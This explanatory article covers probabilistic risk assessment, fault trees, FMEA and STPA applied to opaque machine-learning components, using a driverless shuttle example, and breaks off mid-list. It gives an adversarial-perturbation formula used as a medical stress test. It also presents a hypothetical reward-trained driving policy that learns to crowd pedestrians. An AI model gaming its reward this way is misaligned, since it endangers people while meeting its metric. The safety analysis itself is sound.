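# Probabilistic risk assessment for opaque AI components

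## What probabilistic risk assessment calculates

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often a complex system will have an accident and how much harm will follow. Analysts list the sequences of events that could end in an accident, estimate the frequency of each one, and add up the frequencies of those that end the same way. The method developed in the nuclear industry, where the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first systematic attempt to quantify the risk of reactor accidents. By 2014 every nuclear plant in the United States had a PRA, according to the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), an appendix to its study of the Fukushima accident.

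Engineers built the method around pumps, valves and relays, which they had designed themselves and whose failures they had counted for years. Analysts know much less about a learned component, a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. It is a black box, meaning that engineers can observe its behaviour but cannot read the causes of that behaviour from its internals. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) traces the opacity of advanced AI to the way developers make it. An optimisation procedure fits a very large number of free variables to data, so nobody has a blueprint showing what each part does.

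A driverless shuttle on a fixed route gives a simple example of the arithmetic. Pedestrians enter its path 10 times a year. A learned detector spots them and stops the shuttle, but it misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000. The backup is a separate radar unit with its own emergency brake, which fails 1 time in 100. The assessment uses these figures to calculate how often the shuttle will hit someone.

### Three questions

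Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced every risk analysis to three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? An answer takes the form of a table, and each line of the table is a triplet (s, p, x), in which s describes a scenario, p is its probability and x measures the damage. The risk is the whole set of lines:

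R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), … , (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

Each scenario is a category of events. "Pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes in many places, each causing slightly different damage. The categories must not overlap, or the analyst will count the same event twice.

Kaplan and Garrick preferred to define risk as probability *and* consequence because they thought the common definition, probability multiplied by consequence, was misleading. An accident that kills 100 people once in 1,000 years and an accident that kills one person every ten years both average 0.1 deaths a year, yet few people would regard them as the same risk. They therefore kept the whole list of scenarios. Sorting the list by damage and adding up the probabilities from the worst scenario down gives a curve that shows, for every level of damage, the chance of at least that much. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission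 (NRC), which licenses American reactors, adopted the same three questions in its *White Paper on Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999), but it objected less to multiplying and treated the older definition as already contained in the triplet. The dispute hardly matters for the shuttle example, which has only one kind of bad outcome.

Kaplan and Garrick also distinguished frequency from probability, two words that most people use interchangeably. A frequency is the result of repeated trials and can in principle be counted, such as collisions per year, while a probability is a degree of confidence. They defined the scale for probability using a lottery basket with coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has in drawing number 632 or lower, and the same person can then apply the scale to a horse race that will take place only once. The distinction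 is useful in a PRA because the analyst usually does not know the frequency of a rare accident and can honestly offer only a probability distribution over its possible values.

### Event trees

The NRC's short public guide *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2016) sets out the procedure. Analysts first specify the outcome they want to prevent, which for a reactor is damage to the fuel in the core. They then list the initiating events, which are disturbances that could start an accident sequence, such as a break in a cooling-water pipe, and estimate how often each occurs. For each initiating event, they work out every combination of further failures that would lead to the bad outcome. Finally, they calculate the frequency of each combination and add up the frequencies.

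This step uses an event tree, a diagram that follows an initiating event forward through the success or failure of each safeguard. For the shuttle, the initiating event is a pedestrian entering the path, with a frequency of 10 per year. The tree forks at the detector. If the detector works, the shuttle stops without the radar brake, so only the branch for a miss forks again.

| Detector | Radar brake | Outcome | Calculation | Frequency per year |
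|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works (0.999) | No demand | Shuttle stops | 10 × 0.999 | 9.99 |
| Misses (0.001) | Works (0.99) | Emergency stop | 10 × 0.001 × 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| Misses (0.001) | Fails (0.01) | Collision | 10 × 0.001 × 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The three frequencies add up to 10, so they account for every pedestrian. Only the initiating event is measured per year. The numbers at the forks are probabilities, here two probabilities of failure on demand (the chance that a component fails the next time it is called on) and their complements, so each product is also a frequency per year.

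If the two safeguards fail independently, the collision frequency is 0.0001 a year. That is one collision in 10,000 years for a single shuttle, or one every ten years for a fleet of 1,000 on similar routes. Without the radar brake, the frequency would be 0.01 a year, a hundred times higher. The near miss in the middle row, in which the detector fails but the radar brake prevents a collision, happens only about once a century per shuttle, so an operator would have to wait a long time to check the calculation against events on the road.

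Real assessments contain many initiating events and far longer trees, and they stop at different points. The NRC defines three levels. A Level 1 assessment ends with damage to the reactor core, a Level 2 assessment goes on to estimate how much radioactive material escapes, and a Level 3 assessment estimates health effects and economic losses. Results become less precise at higher levels, since a Level 3 result depends on factors such as the wind. The shuttle calculation stops at the collision and does not estimate injuries, so it is roughly a Level 1 study.

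### Fault trees, gates and cut sets

The event tree needs a probability at every fork. If a company has tested the complete radar brake thousands of times, analysts can use the test record. Often such records exist only for the safeguard's parts, so analysts use a fault tree, which traces one failure back to its causes. According to the NRC's glossary entry *Fault tree*, the failure at the top comes from the event tree, and analysts work downward until they reach parts or operator actions for which they have failure data. The failures at the bottom are called basic events and can include human errors, such as a technician leaving a valve shut after a test.

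Gates connect the levels. The standard account is still the one by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, which they wrote for the NRC's training courses. With an OR gate, the upper failure occurs if at least one of the lower ones does. For two causes A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose the radar brake fails if either its sensor (probability 0.006) or its brake actuator (0.004) fails, and that the two failures are independent. The exact probability that the brake fails is 0.006 + 0.004 − 0.000024 = 0.009976. Analysts usually drop the last term, which gives 0.01, the figure in the event tree. This approximation always overestimates the probability, but Vesely and colleagues consider it very accurate when the probabilities are below about 0.1.

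With an AND gate, the upper failure occurs only if all the lower ones do:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If A and B are independent, P(B given A) equals P(B), and the analyst multiplies two small numbers to get a very small one. The analyst therefore adds probabilities at OR gates and multiplies them at AND gates, and nearly all the very low figures in risk assessment come from this multiplication. But if B always fails when A does, P(B given A) is 1, so the probability that both fail is P(A) and the second safeguard adds no protection.

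Vesely and colleagues show how an AND gate can mislead. In their example, two amplifiers run in parallel, either can do the job, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 1 in a million chance that both fail. But only 90 per cent of failures are open circuits, which leave the other amplifier working. Another 5 per cent are short circuits, which bring down both amplifiers. The remaining 5 per cent are a mixture that a careful analyst would also treat as bringing down both. Each amplifier therefore has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disabling the system by itself, which makes 2 in 10,000 for the two, or 200 times the first answer. The first calculation used the correct failure probability for each amplifier, but it lacked a breakdown by kind of failure, which came from experience with the hardware.

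Once the tree is complete, the analyst looks for its minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that causes the failure at the top of the tree, but would not if any one of the events were removed. The handbook's example is a reactor's water supply with one valve and two pumps, either of which can deliver the water. The flow stops if the valve fails closed or if both pumps fail, so these are the two minimal cut sets. The failure of all three parts would also stop the flow, but it is not minimal because the valve alone is enough. If we use illustrative failure probabilities of 1 in 1,000 for the valve and 1 in 100 for each pump, the valve contributes 0.001 to the probability of losing the flow and the pair of pumps contributes 0.0001. An engineer with money for one improvement should spend it on the valve, since a third pump would barely reduce the total.

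For the shuttle, a collision after a pedestrian has entered the path requires that the detector misses AND that the sensor OR the actuator of the radar brake fails. Multiplying out, as in ordinary algebra, leaves two minimal cut sets:

- detector misses and radar sensor fails: 10 × 0.001 × 0.006 = 0.00006 a year
- detector misses and brake actuator fails: 10 × 0.001 × 0.004 = 0.00004 a year

The two combinations of failures add up to the same 0.0001. Both include a miss by the detector, so halving its miss rate would halve the collision frequency, and any percentage error in the estimated miss rate produces the same percentage error in the total. The detector's miss is also the only basic event in the tree with no parts list underneath it.

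### Deterministic analysis, and why regulators keep it

Safety engineers did a great deal of work before anyone calculated accident frequencies, and most of it used no probabilities. Deterministic fault analysis traces a failure through known causes and effects to a faulty part or design error. If the shuttle's radar brake did not engage in a test, an engineer might follow the signal from the sensor through the wiring to the actuator, find a corroded connector, and replace it. This finding does not depend on how often connectors corrode.

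Nuclear regulators apply the same kind of reasoning in advance. Under the deterministic approach, as the NRC describes it, the regulator assumes that certain accidents, called "design basis events", will occur. It requires safety systems that can prevent or limit their consequences, along with generous engineering margins and quality control in construction. This approach addresses what can go wrong and what the consequences would be, but considers how likely each accident is only implicitly, when the regulator chooses which accidents to include. A PRA addresses all three questions explicitly, covers a much wider range of initiating events, and examines how the plant's systems affect one another.

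A deterministic rule might require the shuttle to stop for a pedestrian even after any single safeguard fails. The shuttle passes, because the detector and the radar brake each cover for the other. It would also pass with a detector that missed 1 pedestrian in 10, although the collision frequency would then be 0.01 a year instead of 0.0001. The probabilistic calculation shows that difference, but it relies on an estimate of 0.001 for the detector's miss probability. The deterministic rule secures a second safeguard without relying on that estimate.

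The NRC uses both methods partly because most American reactor rules predate quantitative risk estimates, and it did not think it could replace them quickly. The better reason is that each method can miss things. A fixed list of design basis events does not rank the risks or add them up, so a plant may meet every requirement and still be vulnerable to a combination that is not on the list. The NRC credits PRA with uncovering subtle weaknesses of this kind in operating plants. But PRA's numbers depend on the completeness of its model, so in 1999 the NRC declined to endorse what it calls "risk-based" decisions, which rest solely on the numerical results. It chose "risk-informed" decisions, which weigh the results alongside safety margins and defence in depth, the principle that safety should never depend wholly on one element of a design. A backup required regardless of the calculated risk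 helps protect the plant if the calculation is wrong.

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations and found that all five combine deterministic and probabilistic elements. They want the same combination for advanced AI, but they think the deterministic part will be harder to provide because it depends on knowing how the system works.

### What the calculation takes for granted

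The figure of 0.0001 collisions a year depends on four assumptions: the list of sequences is complete, the probability at each branch is known, the safeguards are independent, and the system does not change. Multiplying the probabilities does not test any of these assumptions.

The oldest worry about these calculations is completeness, meaning whether they include every important way the system can fail. Suppose that 1 pedestrian in 10,000 steps out so close to the shuttle that no brake could stop it in time. This adds a sequence with a frequency of 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001 a year, ten times the total so far, and no improvement to the detector or the radar will reduce it. Vesely and colleagues describe a system that hardware faults disable with a probability of 1 in a million per month, and that technicians switch off for a five-minute check every month. Five minutes is about 1 part in 10,000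 of a month, so the checks make the system unavailable roughly a hundred times more than the faults do. They warn that a result like 10⁻¹⁶ should be read as a sign that the system will fail much more often than that, in some way the analyst left out.

The National Research Council reports that the operator of the Fukushima plant had estimated that core damage would occur about once in a million years per reactor at full power. The assessments covered only events that begin inside the plant, so they left out earthquakes and tsunamis. They also treated each reactor separately and assumed that one without electricity could draw it from a neighbouring reactor. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, Units 1, 2 and 3 could not do this. The estimate may still have been fair for the accidents that the assessments covered.

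Kaplan and Garrick accepted the objection that any list of scenarios is finite while the real possibilities are infinite, but pointed out that it applies equally to any alternative to the reactor. They proposed adding a category for all the scenarios nobody has thought of, and estimating its frequency from the fact that none has occurred yet. This is reasonable for a type of machine with a long record, because decades without surprises are some evidence that they are rare. A vehicle with a new kind of detector has only a short record, which could be free of surprises even if their frequency were quite high. Garrick does not seem to have considered the matter closed, since he later told a conference on probabilistic safety assessment that incompleteness was the one criticism of quantitative risk analysis that stood out above the rest.

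Analysts also have to estimate the probability at each branch. To estimate how often a turbine shuts down at a given plant, Kaplan and Garrick would combine general knowledge of the turbine's design, the experience of similar turbines at other plants, and the plant's own record, using Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence). All three sources exist because turbines of one type resemble each other and wear out in familiar ways. The rate at which the shuttle's detector misses pedestrians, 1 in 1,000, was invented for the example. In a real assessment, analysts would have to establish that rate for the particular detector, route and pedestrians involved.

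The second multiplication assumes independence. The AND gate requires the probability that the radar brake fails *given that the detector has just missed*, but the calculation uses the radar brake's overall failure rate instead. The two are equal only if the radar brake is no more likely than usual to fail when the detector misses. A common cause failure, in which one shared cause disables both safeguards, would make them differ.

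Finally, the numbers apply to only one system. Vesely and colleagues insist that a design change or a failure produces a different system, and that a changed design needs its own analysis. By their count, a four-engine aircraft that has lost two engines is one of six different aircraft, depending on which two failed. With pumps and valves, such changes are occasional and documented. When a developer retrains the shuttle's detector, the new version may look identical from the outside and have the same place in the tree, but the record of 1 miss in 1,000 is for the old version.

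## Why fault analysis stops at a learned component

The shuttle's fault tree ends at the event "detector misses a pedestrian", and an engineer would try to extend it downward. Several causes fit under an OR gate. Mud may cover the camera, a cable may corrupt the image, or a memory chip may fail. The engineer can break these down further, and manufacturers have counted how often the parts involved fail. But the network can also classify a road as empty when there is a pedestrian on it, even if the camera delivers a clear image and the processor performs every multiplication correctly. No part has broken in that case, so the engineer has no part failure to add below the miss.

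Suppose hardware faults and corrupted data cause 5 of every 100 misses. The longer tree then accounts for 0.00005 of the detector's miss probability of 0.001 and leaves 0.00095 in a single box. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, met the same limit in a fault tree for a hospital process in which a network reads medical scans. Their branch for a wrong output divides into input problems and model problems. The input problems have recognisable causes, such as a wrong data format or an incomplete transfer. For the model problems, they could suggest only that the model might not suit the task or might perform worse than expected, which nearly restates the failure.

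### Three assumptions that fail

A fault tree requires parts that an analyst can study separately. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), which adapts PRA to general-purpose systems, gives the electricity grid as an example. An analyst can draw its generators, lines and transformers, see which ones back each other up, and combine their failure rates. According to the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), this works when the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do in the whole, and have no feedback loops between them. A pump on a test bench comes close enough to meeting these conditions, but a neuron in a network does not. A neuron is a small unit that adds up weighted inputs and passes on the result. Its output usually means something only in combination with the outputs of many others, so there would be nothing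 to check by testing it alone. Its weights are numbers set by training, so they do not wear out as physical parts do. An analyst could therefore list every neuron in the shuttle's detector and still have no failure rate for any of them.

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the British safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), calls the idea of a fault inside an AI component contestable, because nobody engineered the component part by part. The report instead uses "error" for any behaviour that does not meet the design intent.

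That definition requires someone to know the design intent, and the fault tree's second assumption is that a specification states it. A valve that must close within two seconds has failed if it takes three. For a learned component, developers usually write a broad requirement, such as identifying the humans in an image, and rely on the training examples for the rest. Adelard points out that if anyone could state the correct output for every possible input, conventional software could probably do the job. Engineers may disagree about whether the shuttle's detector should report a person sitting in a parked car with the door open, or a child behind a hedge, and those who do will calculate different miss rates from the same recordings. They would still agree about an adult standing in the road in daylight, so some failures are clear, but without a complete specification no analyst can list them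 all.

The third assumption is that analysts know the failure modes in advance. Vesely and colleagues could correct their estimate for the two amplifiers only because engineers already knew how amplifiers fail. Adelard expects AI components to fail in new and surprising ways, which makes it hard to trust that any failure analysis is complete. Unexpected behaviour is also more likely on inputs that the training data represent poorly, including those that arise when another part fails. A detector trained on clean images may behave strangely when mud covers half the lens. The tree shows mud and wrong outputs as separate branches, even though the mud can cause the wrong outputs.

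The consultancy's partial remedy is a catalogue of known "pathologies" that analysts can check when they look for hazards. Examples are hallucination, in which a model produces plausible but false output, and data drift, in which the inputs gradually move away from the training data. Different types of model need different entries, since an image classifier does not hallucinate but can lean systematically towards a wrong answer. The catalogue would help analysts avoid overlooking familiar problems, but it would grow only as people used the technology, so early users would have the fewest entries to work from.

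### Failures belong to regions of inputs

After training, a typical detector is a fixed mathematical function that gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. If x is an image and f(x) is the detector's report, the detector fails on a fixed set of images:

F = {x : f(x) is wrong}

The probability of failure on demand is the probability that the next image belongs to this set:

P(failure) = Σ p(x), summed over all x in F

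Here p(x) is the probability of meeting image x on the route. The probability distribution over all the inputs and conditions a system meets in use is its operational profile. The detector's response to each image is fixed, so the randomness in this formula comes from which images it meets. A detector with unchanged weights could therefore miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 on a university campus and 1 in 100 outside a school.

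Each output depends on a very large number of weights, and the same weights contribute to the outputs for other images, so an engineer generally cannot point to one weight as the cause of one part of F. This makes repair very different from replacing a corroded connector. If the detector misses people with umbrellas, the developer can add pictures of umbrellas and retrain it, but retraining changes its behaviour on every kind of image, and it may start to miss people with prams. Adelard considers the effect of such a change unpredictable for all but the simplest models, and thinks that fixing one error is likely to introduce others.

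F can also have a very irregular shape. An engineer who has seen a valve close at 10 bar and at 20 bar can reasonably assume that it will close at 15. The same reasoning is unsafe for a learned classifier. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) illustrates this with a diagram in which two defects lie between test cases and the tests miss both.

Mercolli and colleagues produced a case of this with a network that outlines the liver in CT scans. They trained it on a data set from 131 patients with liver tumours, and on test images it scored 0.857 on a standard measure of overlap, where 1 is a perfect match. They then altered a test scan using a known method of attack:

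x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ C(f(x), y))

C measures the error between the network's outline f(x) and the correct outline y. Its gradient with respect to the image shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the error. The attack shifts every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that increases the error. The altered scan looked almost the same to a human, but the unchanged network produced a clearly worse outline.

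Images in F can therefore lie beside images that the network handles well, and a good average score does not reveal them. The experiment does not show how often a hospital would encounter such an image. The attack uses noise calculated to do damage, which a scanner is unlikely to produce by chance. Mercolli and colleagues recommend these images as a stress test for extreme conditions, a more modest use than estimating a failure rate.

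### Scoring a network with failure mode and effects analysis

Many industries pair fault trees with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which runs in the opposite direction. A team takes each step in a process, lists the ways in which it could fail, and works out what each failure would do to the final result. It then gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10: O for how often it occurs, S for its severity, and D for how hard it is to detect. Their product is the risk priority number:

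RPN = O × S × D

Mercolli and colleagues borrowed their version from radiation oncology, where clinics already use complex and unreliable equipment on patients. In their example, a scanner produces an image, a network processes it (by marking possible tumours, for instance), and physicians interpret the result before deciding on treatment. These are their scores for the network's step:

| Cause of failure | O | S | D | RPN |
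|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted data connection | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Wrong data format | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

A non-robust model's output may change badly after a small change in the input. This problem scored 3 for occurrence because nobody was expected to attack the system deliberately, 8 for severity because a missed tumour could lead to the wrong treatment, and 10 for detectability because the error might pass unnoticed. The product, 240, is twice the next highest score in the example, which is 120 for human error in interpreting the data.

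The team could complete this row without knowing anything about the network. Mercolli and colleagues say they had to assume it was vulnerable because they lacked details, so the score of 240 reflects their lack of information as well as the danger. They see it as a strength of the method that a clinic can score any network, however opaque, and adjust its checks to match. The score does tell the clinic where to focus, but the analysis treats the network as a single item, just as the fault tree did.

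The score can't replace the missing probability either. On the scale for D, a 1 means that a failure has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing undetected, and a 10 means a chance above 1 in 5, so the score rises tenfold while the probability rises at least 2,000-fold. In the table, the highest score, for the non-robust model, is 48 times the lowest, for a hardware failure. By the definitions behind the scores, a hardware failure occurs and goes undetected in less than 1 in 100 million cases. Even if the model failed in only 1 in 10,000 cases, the bottom of the occurrence scale, its undetected failures would exceed 1 in 50,000 cases, at least 2,000 times the rate for hardware.

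Severity scores are also a problem, because an 8 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 4. Mercolli and colleagues ask whether multiplying the three scores is meaningful and warn that different teams may choose very different values. They also say nobody should use their own numbers as a reference for a real clinic.

### Harm without malfunction

Fault trees and FMEA both start from a failure in a part or a step. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026), a safety engineer at MIT, argues that this leaves out a growing share of accidents. Software, she says, unlike a pump, causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that behaviour is unsafe. In her account, most software-related losses come from mistakes in the requirements.

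The handbook by Leveson and Thomas includes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example of an accident in which the sensors, engines and software each worked as designed. The spacecraft used engines to slow its descent, and its software had to shut them down at the moment of landing. Sensors on the legs were meant to detect touchdown, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew about this noise, but the software requirements did not mention it, so the software responded to the false signals by shutting down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

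Learned components add to this problem because their requirements are broad. Adelard describes systems that meet their requirements but still behave undesirably, and others that reach their goal in a way nobody anticipated. An observer may then find it hard to tell whether the system has failed. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest that an advanced system could itself discover and exploit failure modes that its designers did not know about.

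The shuttle's developer might also train a driving policy and reward it for keeping to the timetable without hitting anyone. The policy might learn to creep towards people waiting to cross, because they step back and let it pass. Sooner or later someone will stumble or not step back, and could be hit even though the detector saw everyone, the brakes work, and the policy is very good at what it was rewarded for. This is a competence-based hazard, in which a system is good at doing something nobody wanted.

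A fault tree can represent this accident once someone has thought of it, because basic events do not have to be broken parts. But an analyst who lists the ways each part could fail has no reason to include "shuttle creeps towards pedestrians".

### Looking for unsafe control

Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then diagram the control structure, showing who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back. Next they examine how each command could be unsafe, and finally they work out scenarios that could lead to the unsafe commands.

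For the shuttle, the loss is a collision and the hazardous state is moving towards a person without enough room to stop. The driving computer can command the brake, and STPA asks the same four questions about this command as about any other:

| Question about the brake command | Possible answer for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Is it unsafe not to give it? | A pedestrian is in the path and the shuttle continues |
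| Is it unsafe to give it? | The shuttle brakes hard with a cyclist close behind |
| Is it unsafe too early, too late or out of order? | The shuttle brakes after it has lost the room to stop |
| Is it unsafe to stop it too soon or continue it too long? | The shuttle releases the brake while a second person is still crossing |

The case in the last row might happen because the first pedestrian hid the second from the camera. The analyst can identify this scenario without examining the network's internals, but could easily miss it in an FMEA because the detector may have reported everything that was visible.

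Researchers have begun to apply the method to AI. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts it to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The paper finds that the method's steps need reinterpreting because they no longer correspond neatly to engineered components. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that the scenarios the method produces could give risk assessments better inputs than an unstructured search for hazards would.

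The best evidence that STPA finds more comes from conventional plants. Leveson reports a comparison by Jamal and colleagues (2022) at a fertiliser plant, where a fire had followed a design flaw. One expert team had used HAZOP, an established method for checking possible deviations such as "no flow" in a pipe. The team recommended 436 actions but missed the flaw. A second team, less than half the size and with less than half the time, used STPA and found it. Neither team knew about the fire. The result is impressive, but it concerns a single plant, and Leveson herself developed STPA. She acknowledges that few scientific comparisons exist and that many published ones have methodological weaknesses.

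PRA analysts have a different complaint, which is that STPA doesn't rank the scenarios it finds or give them probabilities. In *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Koivisto (2025) tried the method on a backup cooling system at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. The plant's existing analysis contained 40 failure modes for 27 components and four kinds of operator error. STPA found all of them and described the human errors in more detail. But it also produced many unranked scenarios, and Koivisto saw little benefit for the extra time. He concluded that using the results in a quantitative model would require more research. The cooling system was a poor place to look for STPA's advantages, since people operate it by hand and it has no automated control, but the missing numbers would be a problem for any system.

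Leveson would probably not accept this as a defect. Her theory defines risk by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, without reference to the probability of failure. That may be enough for a designer deciding whether the shuttle should keep its brake on until the whole crossing is clear. But an operator choosing between a better detector and a second radar unit needs to know how much each would reduce collisions, which STPA cannot estimate. The two methods can work together, with STPA supplying sequences and a fault tree organising them, though the probabilities must still come from another source. Clark (2019) and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories built a combined process for digital equipment in nuclear plants, after researchers working for the power industry concluded that no single method was adequate. Weglian, Riley and Gibson (2023), in *Integrating Fault Tree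 Analysis with System Theoretic Process Analysis*, also found this combination the most promising.

### What interpretability can add

Deterministic fault analysis would become possible again if engineers could read the causes of an output from the network's internals. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do this by working out which internal computations produce which behaviour. If they found that the shuttle's detector relies heavily on seeing legs, this would explain why it missed a woman in a long coat, and engineers could predict that it would also have trouble detecting people behind low walls. The developer could test that prediction and then count how often such people appear on the route. Interpretability would have helped describe a region of F, and a fault analysis can use that description.

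An explanation of one failure would not show that F has no other regions. An analyst can use a pump's parts list to know when the search is finished, but the explanation comes with no such list. It also doesn't give a failure frequency, which depends on the operational profile as well as the network.

Recent assessments suggest that even individual explanations are hard to obtain. Wisakanto and colleagues concluded in 2025 that neural systems still resist analysis by components, despite the best efforts of interpretability researchers. In March 2026 Adelard said more bluntly that current AI technologies cannot meaningfully explain why they produced a given output. It made an exception for simpler models such as decision trees, which are easier to follow, and thought that systems designed to be explainable might bring significant progress. These are safety specialists' judgments about the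 field as a whole, so they do not rule out useful findings about particular networks.

An explanation may also be wrong. Mercolli and colleagues cite adversarial examples built against interpretation methods, in which a small change to the input disrupted the explanation. They still expect interpretability to lower some FMEA scores, but they would not require it before using a network in a clinic.

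Many networks attach a confidence value to their outputs. Adelard advises against treating this value as a probability or basing any reliability calculation on it. If the shuttle's detector reports an empty road with 99.9 per cent confidence, that figure comes from the same network as the detection and can be wrong for the same reasons.

### What a fault tree can still do

The tree can still show how a wrong output gets through the other parts of the system. In the hospital example, Mercolli and colleagues placed an AND gate above the network, so a wrong output leads to a wrong prescription only if the physicians also fail to notice it. The clinic can therefore reduce the risk by improving the physicians' review, even if it learns nothing more about the network. In a second round of the FMEA, the team would lower the score for D, for example from 10 to 2, which would reduce the 240 to 48.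 Mercolli and colleagues would not rely on this barrier alone, and they also want clinics to test the network regularly with their own corrupted and adversarial images.

The tree is equally useful for finding where the system lacks a barrier. These places are the OR gates, and Mercolli and colleagues would begin their quality checks there. In the shuttle, an analyst might discover that one power supply feeds both the detector and the radar brake. If that supply fails on 1 demand in 100,000, it adds 10 × 0.00001 = 0.0001 collisions a year, which doubles the original estimate. The analyst needs a wiring diagram to find this, but no knowledge of the network.

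Designers can also add conventional parts that limit what a wrong output can do. Adelard cites geofencing, which confines a vehicle to certain locations, and interlocks that restrict the positions of valves. A speed governor on the shuttle would work similarly, and analysts could draw a fault tree for it down to its sensor and relay. Such limits make a system less useful, however. A shuttle that never exceeds walking pace is safer but too slow to be of much use. Less usefulness is lost where a conventional program can check an answer before anyone acts on it. A network that proposes designs for a component can still be useful if many of them are bad, as long as the check reliably picks out a good one.

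None of these measures splits the box for the network's own errors into smaller parts. To calculate a collision frequency, the analyst still needs one probability for the whole box, or at least a limit that probability must not exceed.

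## Giving the whole component one failure probability

Analysts usually treat the whole learned component as a single basic event in the fault tree, without looking for causes inside the network. They count how often its outputs are wrong and use the result as the event's probability. They already do this with relays, because they can count how often a relay sticks without modeling the metal in its contacts. For a learned component, the count also depends on which inputs the analysts use and on who decides that an output is wrong.

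### Why a fixed program can have a failure probability

A failure probability expresses uncertainty, even though the detector always responds to the same image in the same way. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, attributes this uncertainty to the assessor, who does not know which inputs make the program fail or which inputs will arrive. The first uncertainty is epistemic (it comes from lack of knowledge), and testing can reduce it. The second comes from chance variation in the world and would remain even if the assessor knew every failing input.

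The formula is the earlier sum over the detector's failing images, with the judgement about failure written out:

P(failure on demand) = Σ O(x, f(x)) × p(x), summed over all inputs x

O equals 1 if the output f(x) counts as a failure and 0 if it does not, and p(x) is again the operational profile. The oracle is the procedure that supplies the value of O. For a valve, the oracle might use a stopwatch, and for the detector it usually relies on a person who marks the pedestrians in the same image.

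Nobody can list every image, so analysts estimate the sum by sampling. If they draw test inputs at random from the operational profile, each test is like tossing a biased coin, and the proportion of failures is an estimate of the failure probability. The comparison holds only if the tests are independent, the oracle is accurate and the program stays the same throughout. When failures are rare, a small number of tests leaves a wide margin of error around the estimate.

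Counting a program's faults does not measure how often it fails. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Testers who look for unusual failures can therefore find many faults and learn little about the failure rate. If they deliberately choose difficult images, the detector's miss rate in the tests will differ from its rate on the road unless they correct for how often they chose each kind of image.

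### How the mix of inputs changes the result

Suppose the shuttle's detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 in ordinary conditions and 1 in 100 in hard ones, such as rain at dusk. On one route, 99 per cent of pedestrians appear in ordinary conditions. The miss probability is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000199

On another route, 20 per cent of pedestrians appear in hard conditions:

0.80 × 0.0001 + 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.00208

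The probability of missing a pedestrian is about 0.0002 on the first route and 0.0021 on the second, so the same detector is ten times as likely to miss one on the second route. Even on the first route, half the misses come from the 1 per cent of cases that are hard. The figure of 0.001 in the original event tree would fit a route where about 9 per cent of cases are hard.

The developer's test images may have a different mix from either route. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, point out that developers normally collect balanced training data because they want the network to do well on every category. If half the test images were hard, this detector's miss rate would be 0.00505, about 25 times its rate on the first route.

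An analyst can correct for this by reweighting the results, but only if they know the mix on the route. The categories also have to capture whatever makes a pedestrian hard to detect. If the detector has trouble with pedestrians carrying umbrellas and nobody recorded umbrellas, the miss rate for "rain at dusk" will vary from town to town.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

Two categories are far too coarse for a network that can handle one image well and fail on another that looks almost the same. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, proposed dividing the inputs into very small cells, and Dong and colleagues developed the method further. Both papers estimate the probability of misclassification per random input, or pmi. An ordinary accuracy test estimates the same quantity if the test set matches the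 operational profile, but it checks only the test inputs themselves. The cell method also checks the inputs around them. Its central formula is

pmi = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ, summed over all cells i

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the chance that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. The calculation is the same as for the two routes, with thousands of categories instead of two.

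Dong and colleagues demonstrated it on a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which a network must sort points on a square into two classes. The points could stand for red and green traffic lights. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the square into cells small enough for every point in a cell to have the same correct label. From the distances between points of different classes, they estimated that cells up to 0.004013 wide would be safe. They chose 0.004, which gave 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
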